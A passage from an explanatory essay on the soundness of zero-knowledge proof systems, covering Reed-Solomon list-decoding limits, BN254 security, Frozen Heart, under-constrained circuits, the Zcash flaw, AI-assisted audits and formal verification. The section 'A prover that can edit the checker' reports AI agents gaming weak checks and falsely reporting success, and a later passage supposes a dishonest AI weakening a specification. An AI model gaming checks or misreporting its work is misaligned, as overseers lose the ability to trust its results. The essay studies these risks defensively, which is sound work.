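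Designers can't yet use this theorem to save queries. Jeronimo bounds the fraction of unlucky values of ζ by n^C/q, where *n* is the number of positions in the code, *q* is the size of the field, and *C* is a constant that depends on the distance from capacity. Suppose *C* were 10, a made-up figure that is probably far too low. For a code with 2^20 positions, n^C would then be 2^200, and an error of 2^−128 would require a field of 2^328 elements. The system that Kim analysed draws its challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements. Jeronimo states that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a particular small code. The strongest conjecture is false, but a slightly weaker version is true for large enough codes and fields. At the sizes people use, the Johnson radius is still essentially the best anyone can prove.

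For some fields, the Johnson radius is close to the true limit. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) studies codes that use every field element as an evaluation point. It shows that over certain binary fields, at rates such as 1/4 and 1/16, the number of nearby codewords grows faster than any polynomial just past the Johnson radius. Independent work by Quang Dao and colleagues gives counterexamples to proximity gaps over binary fields in the same region. Designers who choose binary fields for their fast arithmetic therefore have more reason to stay within the Johnson radius.

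Alrabiah and colleagues also refuted a newer conjecture from a 2026 whitepaper on the S-two proof system. The conjecture was that, over prime fields, the list of nearby codewords has a constant length at any fixed distance below capacity. They found codes of rate about 1/3 with at least *n* codewords at a distance of about 1/2 from one string. A longer list can reduce security because some error terms have the form (list length)/(field size). With a list of 2^20 codewords and a field of 2^124 elements, such a term limits security to 104 bits, however many queries the verifier makes. GPT-6 Astra Pro produced the first versions of the key results, and the human authors simplified the proofs.

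### BN254

The numbers for elliptic-curve systems have also needed revision. Many Groth16 verifiers on Ethereum use BN254, a pairing-friendly curve designed for about 128 bits of security. The curve itself still meets that target, since the best published attacks on it take about 2^127 steps, the square root of its 254-bit group size. The weaker part is the finite field that the pairing maps into. It has p^12 elements, where *p* is a 254-bit prime, so each element is about 3,048 bits long.

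In 2016, Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster version of the number field sieve, the main method for computing discrete logarithms in large fields. BN254 relies on a field of extension degree 12. Because 12 is composite, an attacker can build the field in two stages and work with smaller numbers, which are more likely to split into the small factors the method needs. Later estimates put BN254's security at roughly 100 to 110 bits.

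Nobody has computed a discrete logarithm on BN254, but its estimated security fell by around 20 bits because people found a better algorithm. A zkVM that wraps its proofs in Groth16 over BN254 therefore has at most about 100 to 110 bits of security, even if it makes enough queries for 128. Zcash moved to BLS12-381, which has a larger field of about 4,572 bits, in 2018. Ethereum added support for that curve in 2025 but still supports BN254 because existing contracts depend on it.

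### If discrete logarithms cost a cube root

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that someone found an attack on elliptic curves that takes about the cube root of the group size instead of the square root. (Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed what the weaknesses they reported in December 2026 would cost to exploit.)

The cost would fall from 2^128 to 2^(256/3), or about 2^85, on a 256-bit curve, and from 2^192 to 2^128 on a 384-bit curve. The larger curve would lose more bits, 64 against 43, but would still be as strong as people now expect a 256-bit curve to be. At 10^21 operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for a very large attacker, 2^85 operations take about eleven hours and 2^128 take about eleven billion years.

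BLS12-381 would not help against a better attack on the curve, because its group order is only 255 bits long. Its longer coordinates protect only against better sieves in the finite field.

If an attack's running time grew as the fourth root of the group's size, 128 bits of security would require a 512-bit group. A sieve like the ones for ordinary prime fields would be worse still, since those fields need primes of around 3,000 bits for the same security. At 3,000 bits, elliptic curves would lose their main advantage, which is their small size.

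### What a margin can absorb

Spare bits add much less overhead in some places than in others. In a hash-based system, going from 128 queries to 256 doubles the number of hash-tree openings, so the proof size and the verifier's work also roughly double. If the system wraps its proofs, the final user never receives the longer inner proof, but creating the wrapper takes more work. For curves, the prover does most of the extra work. With simple arithmetic, multiplying 384-bit numbers takes about 2.25 times as long as multiplying 256-bit ones, and raising an element to a power takes 1.5 times as many steps, so each exponentiation takes about 3.4 times as long. The proof grows much less, from 128 bytes on BN254 to 192 on BLS12-381 for Groth16.

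In return, a margin protects users from discoveries that make an attack faster by a limited amount. BN254 lost about 20 bits of security and HAWK-256 lost 26, so a design with 30 spare bits would have stayed above its target in both cases. A 384-bit curve would survive even the cube-root attack. A margin also gives people time to replace a system in an orderly way, which matters when old contracts and hardware stay in use for years.

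A larger security margin does little against an attack that takes barely more work as the parameters grow, such as the one on SIKE. A large quantum computer could break a 384-bit curve with only modestly more effort than a 256-bit one, and the false proofs that Khovratovich and his co-authors constructed would pass however many queries the verifier made. The margin also has to be in the component under attack. A verifier that makes a thousand queries is still unsafe if the prover can find collisions in the hash function.

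Against a prover that may be better at mathematics than the designers, adding queries is therefore safer than using a larger curve. A larger curve protects only if future attacks improve no more than the designers assumed. Using 256 queries instead of 128 at rate 1/2 replaces a conjecture with a theorem, so no later discovery can reduce the security those queries provide. This roughly doubles proof size and verification time, but where users can accept that, there is little reason to keep relying on the conjecture.

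## Bugs, wrong statements and who looks for them

A soundness theorem assumes that the verifier carries out every check in the protocol exactly. In practice, the verifier is a program, which may check less than the protocol requires. Bugs in the prover's software don't affect soundness, because the theorem holds whatever the prover does. But the verifier's code and the formal statement it checks must both be correct, and the prover must have no way to influence the verifier except by sending it messages.

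### A hash that leaves out the claim

In April 2022, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a group of errors it named Frozen Heart. They affected several implementations of Bulletproofs and Plonk, including the popular libraries snarkjs and gnark. The faulty code omitted some public values, such as a claimed output, from the hash used to compute a Fiat–Shamir challenge.

Suppose a program's real outputs, modulo 7, are 1 and 4, which are the values of the polynomial 1 + 3X at X = 0 and X = 1. The prover commits to an honest run of the program. The verifier then checks that the polynomial through the claimed outputs and the one through the real outputs agree at the challenge *r*. If *r* depends only on the commitment, the prover can compute it before deciding what to claim. Say *r* is 2, where the real polynomial is 0 modulo 7. The polynomial 3 + 2X is also 0 there, so the prover claims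 the outputs 3 and 5 and passes. In a field of realistic size, it could pick any false first output and calculate a second output that passes the check.

If the hash had included the claimed outputs, changing them would have changed *r*, and the trick would almost never have worked. *SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of SNARK vulnerabilities, attributes Frozen Heart to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems. Programmers who followed those papers closely could still write a verifier that the soundness theorem didn't cover.

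### One missing equation

A programmer has to translate the intended statement into the equations that a SNARK proves solvable, which together form an *arithmetic circuit*. For example, many programs need to test whether a number *x* is zero. The result *b* should be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The prover supplies a helper value *v*, and the circuit has two equations:

- b = 1 − x · v
- x · b = 0

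If *x* is zero, the first equation makes *b* equal to 1. If *x* is not zero, the second equation makes *b* equal to 0, so *v* must be 1/*x*. Modulo 7, an honest prover with *x* = 3 supplies *v* = 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 = 1.

Suppose the programmer forgets the second equation. Honest provers still supply the right *v*, so every ordinary test gives the right answer. But a cheating prover can supply *v* = 0 and get *b* = 1, which "proves" that 3 is zero. If the program compares two account numbers by testing whether their difference is zero, the prover can make any two accounts match. The cryptography still works, since the remaining equation does have a solution, but that equation alone doesn't express what the programmer meant.

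Programmers rely on helper values because they reduce the computation a proof requires. Chaliasos and colleagues explain that a circuit can check that a number is nonzero with one equation if it uses a helper value, but that without one the number of equations grows with the length of the field's elements, reaching hundreds for the fields in common use. In their sample circuit, the prover supplies a square root and the circuit checks only that its square is correct. Most numbers that have a square root have two, and the circuit accepts either. For example, both 3 and 4 square to 2 modulo 7. Whether this is a bug depends on whether the application needs a particular root.

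A zkVM spares application programmers from writing equations. It proves that certain machine instructions ran correctly, but a compiler produces those instructions from the programmer's source code, so a compiler bug can result in a valid proof about a program that nobody meant to write. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies this risk using known bugs in LLVM, the compiler software that Rust uses. AI agents searched for Rust programs that would trigger 124 candidate bugs. The researchers ran all their agent experiments on a subscription that cost about 180 euros a month and never reached its limits.

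### A prover that can edit the checker

Premise 3 of the argument is that the AI reaches the verifier only through protocol messages. This is easy to arrange when a cloud server sends a proof to someone's laptop, but harder when an AI agent works in the same folder as the program that checks its work.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software in the language Ada/SPARK, with machine-checked proofs that the code was correct. In one case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) also reports false successes, from a system called CryptoProver that writes proofs for existing code. In response, its developers added automatic gates to reject any change that weakens the claim, adds to what users have to trust, or breaks another part of the library. The whole library then has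 to pass the checker again, against specifications that people wrote and the agent did not change. The developers caution that the gates stop only the kinds of cheating they were built to detect.

An agent that edits the verifier doesn't need a false proof, so the bound on the soundness error is irrelevant. The verifier should therefore run on a separate machine, from code that the agent has never been able to change. It also needs a trustworthy copy of the *verification key*, a short piece of data that identifies the program being proved. If the verifier gets this key from the prover, the prover can send the key for a different program.

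If the code that reads incoming proofs has a memory error, a malformed proof might make the verifier's computer run the attacker's instructions. The prover has only sent a message, but the program that receives it no longer behaves like the verifier in the theorem.

### How thinly people had looked

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that launched in October 2016, uses SNARKs to hide who pays whom and how much. On 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found that anyone with the right knowledge could create unlimited counterfeit coins. The proof system's setup had published elements that honest provers didn't need. A cheating prover could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into a proof of a different, false statement that the verifier would accept.

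The mistake was in a 2014 paper by Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza, and the Zcash code reproduced it faithfully. The paper's scheme was a variant of an earlier SNARK and had no full security proof of its own, so premise 1 was never satisfied. Experts had reason to suspect the scheme, because Bryan Parno had found a different soundness flaw in it in 2015. Even so, the second flaw stayed in the literature for about four years. It was also in the running currency for two years, until an upgrade replaced the proof system in October 2018. The company disclosed the flaw the following February. It had found no evidence of counterfeiting, though the hidden amounts made it hard to rule out. It also thought that very few people had the expertise to find the flaw.

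Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities, reported between 2018 and 2024, from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects. The table shows which part of the system each affected and how it was discovered.

| Part of the system | Audits | Disclosures | Bug trackers | Total | Break soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 86 | 10 | 3 | 99 | 94 |
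| Provers and verifiers | 7 | 5 | 11 | 23 | 17 |
| Surrounding application | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 11 |
| Circuit compilers | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 101 | 16 | 24 | 141 | 124 |

Nearly 90% of the vulnerabilities break soundness. Of the 99 in circuits, 95 left some value with too few constraints. The most common causes were a wrong translation of the program's logic into equations (34 cases) and missing checks on inputs (25). In another 14, the code calculated a value correctly but never added the equation that would force the prover to use it.

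These numbers are better evidence of what people have examined than of where bugs are. Most of the audits' findings are in circuits, which projects write themselves and pay someone to review. None of the six compiler bugs and only seven of the 23 in provers and verifiers came from audits, though an error there could affect every project that uses the same library.

The survey found no publicly disclosed case of a malicious attack. This is weak evidence of safety, because a zero-knowledge proof can make a successful attack hard to see. Some blockchains also accept proofs only from approved provers, which keeps outsiders from exploiting bugs but doesn't stop an approved prover from exploiting them.

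### What AI auditors have found

In its earliest tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. Anthropic says these were mistakes in how programmers had implemented the algorithms, unlike the model's later attacks on the mathematics. Other companies have since used AI models to look for flaws in proof systems in particular.

The security firm zkSecurity scanned OpenVM, an open-source zkVM, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, and again when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that the models rated several findings high or critical, but none could be exploited. The firm then ran its own AI auditor, zkao, which follows methods written by the firm's experts. After more than nine and a half hours, zkao returned many findings, including a critical flaw in a library for checking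 pairings.

Pairings are how Groth16 and KZG verifiers decide whether to accept a proof. The verifier usually has to check that a product of pairings equals 1. It first computes a number *f* in a large finite field with p^12 elements, then raises *f* to the power h = (p^12 − 1)/r, where *r* is the size of the group. The product is 1 exactly when f^h = 1. This last step takes a lot of computation, so efficient circuits use helper values instead. In simplified form, the prover supplies two numbers, *c* and *u*, and the circuit checks that

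> f · u = c^λ,

where λ is a fixed multiple of *r*. Raising the right side to the power *h* gives 1, because *r* · *h* is p^12 − 1 and every nonzero element of the field gives 1 when raised to that power. If *u* lies in a suitable smaller field inside the large one, u^h is also 1, so f^h must be 1 as well.

OpenVM's library didn't properly check that *u* belonged to a smaller field. A cheating prover could therefore choose c = 1 and u = 1/f, and the equation would hold for every nonzero *f*. Chaliasos and Pham report that this let the prover forge any pairing equality. A program that used the library to check Groth16 proofs would accept false ones.

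The fault was a missing check in a library that the program included. OpenVM's proving system correctly proved that the program had run as written. The fault affected only programs that used the library, and OpenVM fixed it in version 1.6.0.

Chaliasos and Pham think that plain models failed because the parts of a zkVM depend heavily on one another. Two modules can each be secure alone but insecure together, so an agent that reads one folder at a time may see nothing wrong. This explanation is plausible, but one search lasting many hours isn't enough to show how much of the improvement came from zkao's design. The result does show that four scans by strong models can miss a critical flaw that another AI system finds.

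Earlier that month, *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) described seven bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental library of advanced cryptography. Opus 4.6 found five and GPT-5.3 found one, both with instructions from the firm's experts, and zkao found the other.

| Bug in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors when splitting an RSA key among several people | Critical | Low |
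| A proof in which the prover sets the security parameter | High | Low |
| Combined signatures accepted without checking that the messages differ | Medium | High |
| A number and its negative treated alike in a proof's hash | High | Low |
| A check on shared keys that an attacker can bypass | Medium | Medium |
| Fixed-size integers used for numbers that can be too large | High | Medium |
| Broken access rules in an encryption scheme | Critical | Critical |

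Two of these bugs affected proofs that two discrete logarithms are equal. In one, the verifier took the security parameter from the proof, so a prover could make the challenges short enough to guess. The other resembles Frozen Heart, because the hash didn't distinguish between two inputs that the verifier's equations treated differently. Cloudflare rated both as low severity, which suggests that a broken soundness guarantee doesn't always have serious consequences.

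Trail of Bits spent six months preparing to review Miden, a new zkVM with its own assembly language. Dahlgren (2026) explains in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* that the language had almost no developer tools, so the firm had AI agents build them. The largest was a decompiler, which turns Miden's terse instructions into more readable code. Claude did most of the planning and programming, while Codex reviewed the results. With these tools, the reviewers found that Miden's core library used an input from the prover without validating it. A malicious prover could have forged signatures and stolen money from account holders.

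The flaws in OpenVM and Miden are like the missing equation in the zero test, because in each case the program accepted a value that it should have checked. An AI looking for ways to cheat could search systematically for every place where a program takes a value from the prover.

In April and May 2026, the security firm Least Authority used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to search five repositories of Zcash code. Its *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* lists 47 issues confirmed after human review. Two were in halo2, Zcash's proof-system library, and one of those was rated high. The firm also rejected many duplicates and false alarms.

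### Whether the auditors' evidence is reliable

All three firms sell security reviews, and zkSecurity also sells zkao, so they benefit if readers worry about bugs and believe that AI-assisted audits find them. Readers can check the bugs for themselves because the code and fixes are public, and OpenVM's maintainers agreed that the bug in their code was critical. The tools' overall performance is harder to judge. zkSecurity chose which results to publish and didn't examine every OpenVM finding in depth, so readers can't work out from its posts how often zkao raises false alarms or misses flaws.

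Human auditors lose time to false alarms because they have to investigate each one. zkSecurity writes that AI-generated reports are flooding bug bounty programmes. A cheating prover can check its ideas more easily, by running a copy of the verifier and submitting proofs of a statement it knows is false. If the copy accepts a proof, the attack works. The prover can therefore test thousands of ideas automatically, and only one has to succeed.

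### The same search from the other side

Defenders can run the same test before they release a system. *Lie to Me* (2026) presents LIEZZ, a tool that looks for bugs in the compilers that turn programs into circuits. It runs a program honestly, then replaces some of the prover's values with false ones and checks whether the circuit still accepts them. For one compiler, Corset, checking is fast enough to try many combinations of values from two valid runs. LIEZZ excludes language features that deliberately leave a value unconstrained, so that an accepted false value points to a real bug. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) uses automated testing to look for differences between what a program means and what a zkVM proves about it.

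*SoK: ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) finds that older tools focus almost entirely on circuits written in the language Circom and on missing constraints. They offer little help with newer languages or zkVMs.

General-purpose AI can find some of these bugs. A missing check is usually a *logic bug*, in which the software breaks one of its implicit rules without crashing, so conventional tools that rely on crashes miss it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs and concludes that the simplest methods worked best. This helps small projects that can't afford a specialised system, though zkSecurity's experience with OpenVM suggests that simple prompts may not be enough for densely connected code.

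AI can also check the theorems. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini found a bug that human reviewers had missed in a paper by Guan and Yogev on short non-interactive arguments. The flaw in Zcash also began in a paper, so this kind of review could prevent serious damage.

It is hard to measure how well AI finds flaws in proofs, because a wrong proof doesn't crash. Mai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, built an auditing system called A0 around three written guides. One tells the agent how to search, another lists the known flaws in each test case, and the third explains how to award credit. Experts revise the guides when they find a case the guides don't handle properly. A0's score therefore measures how well the agent's findings match what experts currently recognise as flaws. If the agent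 finds a real flaw that isn't on the list, an expert has to notice that the agent is right.

Defenders see the code before release and can fix it, but they have to keep searching as models improve. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 one day before Least Authority delivered its results, too late for the new model to be included. An AI company may also have an unreleased model that finds bugs no public model can. If that model is the prover, a clean audit by weaker models provides limited reassurance.

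### Proofs that cover every input

A machine-checked proof can avoid this race between prover and auditor. A routine that takes two 128-bit numbers has 2^256 possible inputs, far too many to test, but a proof can cover all of them. The proof checker follows fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on whether the prover is a better programmer than the auditor.

In the Miden project, AI agents built a model of the virtual machine in Lean. Dahlgren reports that they then produced 95 machine-checked correctness proofs covering a large part of the core library. A few years ago, such proofs would have been too expensive for most audits because people had to write them by hand.

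Others have formalised the soundness theorems themselves. Bolton Bailey and Andrew Miller used Lean to check soundness proofs for Groth16 and several related SNARKs. Azucena Garvía Bosshard, Jonathan Bootle and Christoph Sprenger did the same for sum-check in Isabelle, the proof checker that Kim also used for GKR. These results would help catch a mistake like the one in Zcash's proof system, but not the Frozen Heart bugs, because a correct theorem about a protocol doesn't show that anyone's code follows it.

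To protect a zkVM user fully, people would need to prove that the protocol is sound, that the verifier's code implements it, that the equations describe the simulated processor correctly, and that the compiler preserves the meaning of the user's program. These proofs must also use the same definitions. If one proof assumes that inputs are below 2^32 and another allows larger ones, the system can have a bug even though both proofs are correct.

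Proofs about machine code don require trusting the compiler. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where testing tools feed data into the libraries. They show that the program exits normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of its own internal checks.

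A proof like this would stop a malformed message from taking over a verifier through a memory error. It wouldn't show that the verifier rejects false statements, because a program that accepts every proof could also be free of memory errors.

category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of critical parts of the Monad blockchain uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. But most verification tools depend on large programs that can themselves contain bugs. Verus, the tool that CryptoProver uses, normally relies on a solver called z3, and a bug in z3 could make Verus accept a false claim.

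*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) removes some of this dependence. When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, it also writes a certificate, which a much simpler program checks. AI agents wrote several such checkers and proved them correct. One is as fast as the fastest unverified checker for the same format. With these checkers, users no longer had to trust z3 for the libraries in the study. A correct checker accepts no certificate for a false claim, so this part of the system needs no hardness assumption.

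### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encoder for post-quantum cryptography that passed verification but worked for only one set of parameters. In another case, key-derivation code had elements in the wrong order and still passed every check. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Ada/SPARK examples support their argument.

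The problem becomes worse if one AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, because a single misunderstanding can appear in all three. A dishonest AI could also weaken the specification on purpose, and the checker would still accept its work. People therefore need to read the specification even if they never read the proof, which is practical only if the specification is short. "The verifier rejects every proof of a false statement except with probability 2^−100" fits on one line, but defining a false statement for a zkVM requires describing every instruction of a processor.

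Verified code also depends on unverified software. jmason.ie (2026) features a report of two bugs in a program with machine-checked proofs in Lean. One let an attacker make the program stop working, because the specification didn't cover that behaviour. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that compiled Lean programs run on. Both AI and conventional testing tools had great difficulty finding errors in this program, so the proofs had clearly helped, but neither bug was in the part they covered.

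A proof about a program normally also assumes that the hardware runs it and stores its values correctly. Anthropic's proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A real chip can have design errors, and a memory fault can change a stored value. The verifier's final answer is a single bit, and someone with physical access to the machine might be able to change it without touching the code.

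Machine checking doesn't make a hardness assumption more likely to be true. If someone had proved in Lean that SIKE was secure as long as its underlying problem was hard, that proof would still pass the checker today, even though SIKE is broken.
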